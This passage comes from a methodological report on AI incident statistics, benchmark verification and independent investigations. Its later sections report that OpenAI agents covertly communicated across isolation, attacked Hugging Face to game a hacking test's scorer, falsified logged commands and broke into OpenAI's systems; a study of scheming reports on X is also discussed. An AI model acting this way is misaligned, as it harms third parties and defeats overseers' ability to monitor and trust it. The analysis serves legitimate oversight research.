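A report that lacks some of these details can still support a narrower claim. The database's record of the Hugging Face attack lists GPT-5.6 Sol and an unidentified unreleased model, which is enough for a claim about OpenAI's systems in general. But the record doesn't show which model did what, so nobody can use it to establish that Sol could have carried out the attack alone, or to measure Sol's improvement over an earlier model.

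The log matters most because a summary can easily make a decision look like the agent's own when it came from the agent's instructions. Where the log includes the agent's written reasoning, researchers should rely more on the agent's actions than on that reasoning, since Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

Full logs can contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the report. Investigators who want the rest may need to ask quickly. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and could keep those it flagged as violating its policies for up to two years. It had agreements with some customers to store nothing.

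Common reporting forms could make these details a routine part of incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks to 29, but makes only seven mandatory. A short mandatory list encourages more people to report, but leaves many reports with too little detail to support a claim about capability. A sensible compromise would be to accept short reports from the public and require the four items above from the company that ran the agent, since usually only that company has them.

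## Turning incident counts into rates

If a database lists 10 incidents caused by AI agents one year and 60 the next, the agents have not necessarily become more dangerous. The count also depends on how much people use agents and how much of the resulting harm reaches the database. Roughly:

recorded incidents ≈ exposure × harmful events per unit of exposure × chance that the database records an event

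In an invented example, companies give agents four times as many tasks in the second year. The agents become half as likely to cause harm on each task, and the database becomes three times as likely to record any harm that occurs.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harmful events per million tasks | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 400 | × 2 |
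| Chance of entering the database | 5% | 15% | × 3 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 60 | × 6 |

The count rises sixfold, although total harm only doubles and each task becomes safer. Someone who saw only the counts couldn't tell this apart from a case where use and reporting stayed the same and agents became six times as dangerous.

In the AI Incident Database's guide for users, Atherton and McGregor similarly tell researchers not to use incident counts to compare how safe systems are unless they can justify an estimate of exposure and explain how the database's coverage is skewed. They add that a company may have a high count simply because it sells many products.

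### Six steps into a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps that an event must pass to enter a public database. The examples in the table draw on this paper and on Atherton and McGregor's guide.

| Step | What has to happen | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | Slow or diffuse harm, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes |
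| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI contributed | Harm that looks like ordinary administration |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Harm in unregulated fields with few official records |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Failures inside private organisations |
| Capture | The database finds the report | Events that the English-language press doesn't cover |
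| Scope | The event fits the database's case definition | Whatever that definition excludes |

The losses at each step multiply, so an event with an 80% chance of passing each of the six steps has a 26% chance of passing them all. If the chance at each step rises to 90%, the overall chance rises to 53%, and the count doubles without any change in the harm.

A small group of people can also affect how many incidents are captured. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, or 84%. If a few of the most active lost interest, the count could fall. The OECD's monitor doesn't depend on contributors because it collects news articles automatically, but it can't find events that its news outlets never covered.

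The incidents that get through all six steps are therefore an unrepresentative sample. A fatal driverless-car crash is much more likely to enter a database than years of unfair credit decisions in a country with few reporters.

### Choosing the denominator

Exposure should measure opportunities for the harm being counted. It is easiest to estimate for driverless cars, because companies must report certain crashes to the US road safety regulator and the industry publishes estimates of the miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a 1.9-fold rise, but they estimate that the cars' mileage rose 3.3-fold, from 57 million to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4.

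Even here, the denominator is uncertain. The mileage figures for the whole industry stopped in May 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues scaled up the total for Waymo, the largest operator, assuming that its share of the miles was midway between 49% and 68%. The 49% is Waymo's share of the industry's miles in May 2025, but the 68% is its share of the crash reports, which approximates its share of the miles only if its cars crash about as often as everyone else's. Using 49% alone gives about 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2025, a fall of roughly a half, and using 68% alone gives about 7.5, a fall of roughly a fifth.

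Dividing by a convenient denominator can be worse than reporting the raw count. About 249 million American adults use the internet, a number that has hardly changed since 2023. Dividing online scams by internet users would therefore give a "rate" that rose almost exactly as fast as the count, even if the whole increase came from scammers sending more messages.

AI agents bring another difficulty, because their tasks are getting longer. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in each hour of work. Its chance of causing one during an eight-hour task is then 7.7%. If companies move from one-hour to eight-hour tasks, incidents per task will rise almost eightfold while incidents per hour stay the same. Hours of work or actions taken would be a better denominator than tasks for a series that covers several generations of agents.

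Outsiders seldom know either the number of incidents or the number of runs in which they could have occurred. AISI's July 2026 tests are an exception, with unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or 8%. If AISI repeated the tests under the same conditions with next year's models, the two percentages would be much easier to compare than two counts from a news database.

### A method for working with poor data

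Mengesha and colleagues' framework is for worse data than this. The analyst first writes a monitoring question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

- S is the subject, meaning who or what is at risk.
- O is the opportunity, meaning what exposes the subject to the harm.
- R is the risk event, which has to be countable.
- T is the timeframe.

S and O define the exposure, and R defines the harm. The analyst then estimates both for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

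1. An authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports, measures the quantity directly.
2. The analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and user numbers.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The result gets the confidence level of its weaker estimate. Excellent crash records can't rescue a poor estimate of mileage.

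Finally, the analyst compares the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per unit of exposure:

| | Exposure falling | Exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Concentrating | Escalating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Receding | Mitigating |

None of these classes depends on the total amount of harm. A "Mitigating" trend can involve a large and growing number of victims if use grows faster than safety improves.

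The framework also has a fifth class, "Unclassifiable", for trends the evidence can't establish. In the version that allows for uncertainty, this class includes any trend that is flat to within about 5%. That is a mistake for long-term tracking. If perfect records showed that the number of users hadn't changed and harm per user had doubled, the result would be "Unclassifiable" despite clear evidence of worsening. A separate class for "no change" would solve this.

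### The chatbot self-harm case

The paper's main case is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The monitoring question is how many of these conversations involved the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues first looked for matching records in two incident databases, then estimated the totals from other sources. The last row and most of the growth figures are calculated from their numbers.

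| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching records | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Of which individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| OECD monitor, matching records | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

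The number of raw records grew six- to tenfold, but not all of them describe separate real-world incidents. The 12 records from 2025 in the AI Incident Database include three safety tests, in which testers drew out such responses, and three composite stories about a general pattern. Two of the composites alone raised the estimated number of harms in that database from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The OECD's monitor contained many duplicates as well as composites.

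After cleaning, both databases show a threefold rise in individual cases, matching the estimated growth in conversations. The numbers are far too small to conclude that the rate per conversation stayed the same, and the framework's procedure excludes a database trend if either period has fewer than three matches. The databases also mostly record deaths and physical harm, while the monitoring question is about what the chatbot wrote.

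The estimates in millions depend on several assumptions:

- OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply this to every major chatbot, in both years.
- They estimate that 60% of ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They apply these percentages to other chatbots too.
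- They estimate that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, filling the gaps in the data with straight lines.

On these assumptions, harm rose by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper mistakenly writes the division as 3/1.7.) Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the class is "Mitigating".

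The fall in harmful responses per conversation is supported by less evidence than the two separate estimates suggest. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harmful responses by multiplying conversations by the percentage of undesirable responses. Dividing by conversations therefore just returns that percentage, which averaged 60% in 2024 and about 33% in 2025. The user numbers affect only how much each month counts towards the average, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from results OpenAI reported for its own models. Those results came from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so applying them to ordinary conversations probably overstates the total harm.

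Yearly totals also hide a reversal. If each affected user has one conversation, the assumptions give 34 million × 0.15% × 60%, or about 31,000 harmful responses a week, in January 2024, and 243 million × 0.15% × 8%, or about 29,000, in December 2025. Total harm must have climbed until the summer of 2025 and then fallen steeply, but comparing the two years shows only a rise. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier misses such changes within a period.

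### What the 58.6% means

To allow for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then simulated many possible combinations and reported these weights:

- Mitigating: 58.6%
- Unclassifiable: 31.6%
- Escalating: 9.8%

In simulations with the same inputs as the published weights, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of runs, rises in about 14%, and stays nearly flat in the rest. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and treats only the remaining 68% as classifiable. It then divides this 68% between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in the ratio 82 to 14, which gives the published weights. The 58.6% for "Mitigating" is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation, which is about 82% in these simulations.

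The penalty is a reasonable way to discourage overconfidence, but the simulation wrongly treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, when one estimate was calculated from the other. If the user numbers were double the true figure, both estimates would be doubled and their ratio wouldn't change, but an error in the response percentages would change it. A better simulation would vary those percentages and how far they apply to other companies' chatbots.

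### When biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend can be more reliable than the estimates behind it, because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods using the same method. The decomposition shows why:

growth in count = growth in exposure × growth in harm per exposure × growth in the chance of recording

If a database records 5% of harmful events in both years, the last term is 1, and the analyst doesn't need to know that the figure is 5%. This is a strong argument for comparing periods, but it works only if the bias multiplies the count by the same factor in each one.

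A change in how incidents are classified makes counts from before and after the change hard to compare. The rise from 8 records to 77, for example, may partly reflect the OECD's switch to a new classification system in November 2024. Reporting delays can also distort counts for the latest months.

Even a constant error doesn't cancel out when comparing years if it adds to the count instead of multiplying it. For example, if a database contains 50 false entries every year and its genuine entries double from 50 to 100, the total rises by only 50%, from 100 to 150.

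A bias can also be stable for every group and still distort the total. Suppose a database records 10% of harmful events in English-speaking countries and 1% elsewhere, and that AI use is growing only elsewhere:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in English-speaking countries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Events elsewhere | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| All events | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Recorded incidents | 110 | 130 |

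Harm doubles, but the count rises by just 18%. An analyst could avoid this by calculating the trend separately for each group.

The chatbot case has the same weakness, because it applies OpenAI's figures to a growing number of conversations on other companies' products. OpenAI's share of chatbot traffic fell to around 60% by the end of 2025. If the other products still gave undesirable responses 60% of the time in December, the overall figure would have been about 29% instead of 8%. That would still be an improvement on 2024, but a much smaller one.

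A bias that varies with AI use is the hardest to remove. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series: records in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and reports and enforcement figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, tokens and business spending. The incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index grew 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell to about 20% of its 2023 level.

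Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of them. This check guards well against a fault in one series but not against a bias that several share. The researchers suspect that as AI becomes routine, more of its failures go unreported. If the chance that an event entered the incident index fell fivefold over the two years, that alone would explain nearly all of the decline.

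Trout and colleagues' only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. The numerator and denominator match better here, but OpenAI may also have become better at finding violations, in which case the ratio would understate any real improvement. The researchers treat their overall result as showing only the direction of change, and three yearly data points can't support much more.

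### Scheming incidents on social media

Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to deal with a growing number of posts when they counted signs of scheming in AI conversations shared on X. They compared the first month of their data, which began on 12 October 2025, with the last, which ended on 12 March 2026.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
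| Posts that passed a first screening for scheming | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

Incidents grew almost three times as fast as the screened posts, and the share of those posts that contained credible evidence of an incident rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. If people had only become more talkative about scheming, incidents and screened posts should have grown at about the same rate. The same AI model scored all the screened posts, so a change of grader can't explain the rise. Statistical tests also found that the rise was very unlikely to be due to chance.

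These comparisons partly control for growth in posting, but not for growth in use. Several widely used AI agents and agent frameworks came out during the five months. If the use of agents tripled, that alone could account for most of the growth in incident counts that increased posting doesn't explain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no usage figures and say that their method can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme.

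The number of screened posts is also an imperfect measure of reporting. If an increase in real incidents causes more people to post about scheming, dividing by the number of posts removes part of the increase that the researchers want to measure. The rate could also rise without any change in how AI systems behave if users have learned to attach better evidence. An incident needed a score of at least 5 out of 9 to count, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so slightly better screenshots could push many more posts over the threshold.

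X users are disproportionately technology professionals, and people who work under confidentiality rules often can't share what they see. Some of the incidents may also be ordinary malfunctions, because a model that misunderstands an instruction can look like it is disobeying. If these biases stayed constant over the five months, they would affect the trend less than the level, but nobody has checked whether they did.

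The study is therefore good evidence that reports of scheming rose faster than general discussion of it, but weak evidence that agents became more likely to scheme in a given hour of work. The companies that run the agents could settle this by publishing the number of sessions and the share their monitoring flagged, measured the same way each month.

### Harms without a usable rate

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify three of the harms they examined: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, and investment scams that use deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people).

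For cyberattacks, it is unclear even whether harm is rising or falling. A large annual survey by Verizon, a telecommunications company, recorded 117 data breaches at big financial firms in one year and 50 in the next. Over the same period, breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, most of them at firms of unknown size. The survey's mix of contributors also changes every year. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and nobody counts failed attacks, which the denominator would have to include.

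Campaigners have documented about two wrongful arrests a year involving facial recognition, which is certainly an undercount. A rate would divide the number of wrongful arrests by the number of all arrests based on facial recognition, but no one systematically counts even the searches run by state and local police. Mengesha and colleagues instead estimated the share of US jurisdictions that use the technology, extrapolating from a survey that ended in 2020. Their estimate for 2025 ranges from 25% to 56%. This measure also misses growth within each jurisdiction, since a police force that goes from ten searches a year to a thousand still counts once.

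Deepfake scams have better records of harm. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. But 2025 was the first year for which the FBI reported how many mentioned AI (about 4,400), so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the authorities or a consumer body. The number of attempted scams is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would make the trend "Mitigating", but they leave it unclassified because this is a guess.

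Cyberattacks and scams are especially hard to measure because attackers don't disclose their attempts, and many targets never notice or report the ones that fail. Wrongful arrests should be easier, since police forces could log every facial recognition search and every resulting arrest. A law requiring them to publish those logs would provide the missing denominator.

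## Independent verification and replication

An organisation can publish a wrong result without noticing, even if it defines its test carefully, fixes the conditions and logs every run. Outsiders may catch the mistake, but people use the word "replicated" for at least four different checks, and each catches different mistakes.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose (the case is invented) that a company says its new model solved 72% of 200 programming tasks.

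The easiest check is to redo the arithmetic. If the company has published its list of passes and failures, anyone can count 140 passes and correct the score to 70%. This catches calculation errors. In a fuller reanalysis, researchers can also question the statistical method, as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's data. Neither check can show whether the runs were fair, because both rely on the results of those runs.

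An outside tester can also rerun the test with the same tasks and stated conditions. If the company reported 70% and the tester gets 58%, the gap is too large to plausibly be luck, so the company may have allowed extra attempts or used a setting it didn't mention. A second score of 70% would make those explanations unlikely, but it wouldn't rule out leaked answers or faulty tasks, which affect every run in the same way.

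Repeating the study with new tasks can show whether the original score depended on something peculiar to the original tasks. If another team writes 200 equally hard tasks to the same specification and the model solves only half of them, the original score probably did. Both sets might still favour tidy work that a program can grade.

Finally, researchers can try to reach the same conclusion by another method. They might give the new model to a random half of a company's programmers and the old model to the rest, then measure which group finishes sooner. If the group with the new model does, a flaw in the benchmark's design can't be the whole explanation for its higher benchmark score. Costa recommends this kind of triangulation. It helps only to the extent that the methods differ, and METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index may share a fault even though they agree.

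A claim about how fast AI capabilities are changing needs independent checks on old models as well as new ones, because retesting only some of the models can distort the trend.

### Grades of independence

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) grades independent verification from 0 to 2. A field such as mathematics gets 0 if only developers have reported scores, 1 if independent testers have covered some of the benchmarks or models, and 2 if their coverage is broad. For a single result, a finer scale is more useful. This one is a synthesis:

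| Who produces the result | Example | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, with its own model as grader | Anthropic's index of research led by Claude | The data, the method and the grader |
| The developer | OpenAI's 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-2 | The settings and the choice of runs |
| Outsiders, from the developer's data | METR's study of Anthropic's progress | That the data are complete |
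| Outsiders, testing a model on the developer's servers | ARC Prize's 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-2 | That customers get the same model |
| Outsiders, testing a model anyone can download, with their own budget | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | The outsiders' own competence and motives |

ARC Prize verified Sol's ARC-AGI-2 score, while Astra's, which is 2.5 points higher, comes from OpenAI's own table. Because the tester changed along with the model, the difference may not be due to the model alone. A fair comparison would use ARC Prize's figures for both models or OpenAI's for both.

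Developers' tables can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra. In the early copies, Astra's hallucination rate (how often it made things up) was 4.2% and Sol's was 12.2%. In a copy made about three hours after the first, the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and four other measures had also changed. Sol's rate went from 2.9 times Astra's to 4.7 times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of how the available model performs. That may be true, but outsiders would need the underlying runs to tell which pair of rates is more accurate.

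An evaluator can be independent of the developer without being neutral. CAISI has no stake in DeepSeek's success, but it is part of the US government, which sees China as a rival in AI. CAISI used a fixed suite of benchmarks and matched one of DeepSeek's published scores, and these are better reasons to believe its results than its independence alone.

### Anthropic's research index

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate was 26% for August, up from under 1% for February. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

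There are two separate worries about this. A model may favour its own work, and different models may apply different standards. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) separates them by having eleven models grade one another's conversations as well as their own. For each pair of assistant and grader, it calculates:

favouritism = score − assistant's average − grader's average + overall average

Suppose an assistant averages 40% across all graders, a grader averages 60% across all assistants, and the overall average is 50%. The expected score for that assistant from that grader is then 50%, so a score of 63% contains 13 points of favouritism. The largest value in the study was 12.9 points, when Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model, graded itself.

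Differences in strictness were larger. The average scores the graders gave ranged from 40% to 72%, a slightly wider spread than the assistants' own averages. *OPOR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on writing reports about public opinion, found a similar pattern with two graders. DeepSeek-V3 raised its own reports' scores by 0.03 points and GPT-4o lowered its own by 0.02. On identical reports, however, DeepSeek-V3 gave an average of 4.02 and GPT-4o gave 3.62. Favouritism had a more serious effect in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), where models both wrote and graded the tests, mainly on translation, and each model ranked itself first relative to the consensus of its peers.

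If the same version of Claude rated both months by the same standard, a constant bias would distort the rise much less than the 26% level. If Anthropic switched to a newer version between the two months, some of the rise could come from a grader that gives higher scores for the same work. Anthropic could check this with little work by having the August grader re-rate February's work, and having people and another company's model rate a random sample from both months. Until someone does this, the index is reasonable evidence that Claude's role grew, but poor evidence of how fast it grew.

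### How much higher developers' own scores are

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the developers' scores with its own. The differences ranged from −2.7 points for Mistral Large to +2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick, and none was statistically significant.

Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so a comparison for a single model was unlikely to detect a difference smaller than about 5 points. Averaging across models gives a more precise estimate. Excluding Mistral's score, which came from a third party that the company endorsed, the other seven developers' scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. If the errors are independent, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from no inflation to about 3 points.

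*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project from the research fellowship SPAR, found a larger gap. It compared 194 pairs of scores, each with a developer's score and an independent score for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were higher by an average of 5.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6 according to the project's summary page (SPAR, 2026). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

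The two results are compatible because Donahue's pairs come from 15 benchmarks, not just GPQA Diamond, and set-ups can differ less on multiple-choice tests like GPQA Diamond. Even so, The Decoder reports that one model's GPQA Diamond score varied between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points.

Readers therefore shouldn't treat Donahue's 5-point average gap as a measure of dishonesty or subtract it from every developer's score. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, an AI model matched the pairs and, where the records were incomplete, judged whether the test methods were the same. An audit of the project listed 27 problems, including a tendency to select reasoning versions of models. *How We Built This* also illustrates the method with a gap of 0.2 points and calls it typical of the overall average,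 which can't be right if the average is 5.0.

A gap between a developer's result and an outside result can be hard to explain, partly because an outside test can unintentionally favour one model. In an older case, according to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 48.9% of SWE-bench Verified, but the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got 30%. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 came first in Cuadron's test with 53%, possibly because the model had been used to develop the test procedure.

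Mixing independent and self-reported scores would distort a trend. If a series of independent scores ends with a self-reported one that is 5 points too high, the last gain will look 5 points too large.

Most published benchmark results have no second score to check them against. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. That party was often a public leaderboard, so the share of results that are unchecked claims by developers is lower than 98.2%.

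Where different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (52%). This overstates the disagreement, because the threshold is not adjusted for chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, two runs will differ by more than 5 points about 30% of the time. Still, 52% is high, and the records seldom contain enough detail to explain the differences. Of all results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. In 180 pairs of scores, one from the developer and one from an outsider, the developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' contained 17% of them on average.

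### Fifty-two results from one programme

Scores can come from outsiders and still depend heavily on one organisation. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. He measures this concentration with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

effective number of sources = 1 / H

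Each s is one source's share of the results. With two equal sources, H is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5, and the effective number is 2. METR's share is 52/71, or 73.2%, which contributes 0.536 to H. The other 15 sources have small shares and together add less than 0.01. H is 0.542, so the 16 sources are equivalent to 1.85 equal sources.

The figure depends on what counts as a result. METR's 52 entries in Costa's record are a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 models, and each pair comes from one curve fitted to the same runs. If each model is counted once, METR has 26 of 45 results and the effective number is about 2.9. Costa also chose his systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's horizons, so METR's share in the wider literature is probably smaller.

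Repeated measurements by one organisation aren't replications because they can share errors. If any two of n measurements have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of this many independent measurements:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If 52 measurements have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), they are equivalent to 1.96 independent measurements. Testing another hundred models with the same tasks and human timings would barely raise that number, because its limit at this correlation is 2.

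This formula applies to the average level. METR's trend is less vulnerable to error because errors common to every model don't change it. But if METR misjudges the length of its longest tasks, the slope will be wrong, and more measurements with those tasks will make it look more certain without correcting it.

Costa complains that no other programme has measured the same models as METR for long enough to estimate METR's particular biases. He doesn't blame METR, whose published corrections and limitations made much of his audit possible. Suppose a second organisation tested ten of the same models with its own tasks and timings. If its time horizons were always 1.5 times METR's, the two would agree on the doubling time. But if the ratio rose from 1 for the oldest model to 4 for the newest, they would disagree by two doublings about how much AI had improved.

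### Obstacles to replication, and some remedies

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret is the best protection against contamination, but it prevents outsiders from rerunning the test. A trusted third party could hold the questions, run them on models for anyone with a good reason, and let a second group check a random sample of the questions for errors. Readers would then have to trust the third party, so it should take neither money nor board members from the companies whose models it tests. Other researchers can also write new tasks to the published specification, which is a stronger check than rerunning the original test.

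Developers withdraw old models, which makes later reruns impossible. Costa's standing panel of open-weight models solves this for part of the range. For closed models, testers can save the full transcripts of their runs. Anyone with access to them can regrade the answers and look for cheating years later, but a transcript can't show how the model would have done on a second attempt. Publishing transcripts may leak the questions, so the third party that holds the questions could hold the transcripts too.

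Cost is a more manageable problem, because checkers can rerun just a sample of the tasks. Suppose a developer claims 80% and an outsider reruns 50 randomly chosen tasks. If the true rate is 60%, the rerun will show a statistically significant gap about nine times in ten. If the true rate is 75%, it will do so only about one time in six. Small reruns therefore usually catch large errors but miss gaps of the average size that Donahue reports. Comparing results task by task would help, if developers published their results for each task.

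The hardest obstacle is that outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test unreleased models or read private logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They were conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they acknowledge that this affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

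An evaluator embedded in the company, with standing access to its models, logs and staff, would not have to negotiate for each dataset. But embedded evaluators could become too close to their hosts, and the company could still end the arrangement. Fixed terms would help, such as a right to publish and a rule that the company can't declare questions out of scope. A legal duty to admit investigators after serious incidents would go further. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests narrower early investigations could get the basic facts out sooner.

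### Sources for an incident

Nobody can rerun an incident, so verification depends on finding people with separate evidence of what happened. Atherton and McGregor give the AI Incident Database's editors an order of preference for the source on which they first base a record:

1. a primary public document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's disclosure;
2. an independent report with clear sourcing and enough detail;
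3. a specialised or local source with facts found nowhere else;
4. a first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

This ranking of sources helps establish that an event occurred, but its top category includes both courts and companies describing their own failures. Atherton and McGregor warn that primary sources can be authoritative about what an institution did but still worded to protect it from blame, and they think the strongest records often combine such documents with journalism. The database includes allegations without a ruling on each one, and an entry needs only one adequate source. A claim about AI capability should meet a higher standard, under which ten articles based on one company statement count as one source.

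### The Hugging Face investigations

The reports on the July 2026 attack came out over six weeks:

| Date | Report |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 29 July | OpenAI says it is working with the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group |
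| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

Hugging Face's disclosure is the best independent evidence that the attack took place. It came three days before OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity that led it to the attack, so the victim and the operator each had their own evidence. According to OpenAI's July statement, which was later updated (OpenAI, 2026), CrowdStrike's role is to help validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models did on both companies' networks. CrowdStrike was OpenAI's adviser, so its involvement adds expertise but is less independent than Hugging Face's own detection.

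METR and Redwood carried out a single joint investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

Two of the three visits were follow-ups. After the first visit, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put together the data, and after the second, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts. On the last visit, they also discovered a mistake that a single short visit would have left in the report. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' project, but it was part of an agent's name.

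OpenAI decided which dates were in scope, could redact anything that wasn't public, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The two August reports agree on the main events. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to try to do better on a hacking test. Both reports name GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The reports differ slightly on motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for possible solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

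This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both reports rely on OpenAI's logs, and the outside investigation informed OpenAI's own. A second reading of the same logs can catch misinterpretation but not missing data, and Wijk and colleagues say that their datasets missed a small part of the relevant activity. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they say these agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents being studied had made the record show a different command from the one they ran, though only on a small scale.

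The investigation changed the public account of how many agents attacked Hugging Face. People had previously thought it was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The article also says that the 700 agents attacked over six days, but that is roughly the period for which the investigators studied the agents' messages. The attack itself began only on 11 July. Anyone using the incident as data should therefore take the dates from the reports rather than the news coverage.

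Several important claims still rely on OpenAI's word, supported at most by its advisers. One is that the unreleased model, not Sol, drove most of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) repeats this but attributes it to OpenAI's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Another is OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed, including a 27 June alert, after which staff let the test continue. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their scope excluded confirming the report, as well as the company's response and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

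OpenAI's list of what the agents accessed at Hugging Face, including four private code repositories, is easier to check because Hugging Face could compare it with its own server logs and publish the result.

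## Whether to admit, downgrade or exclude a record

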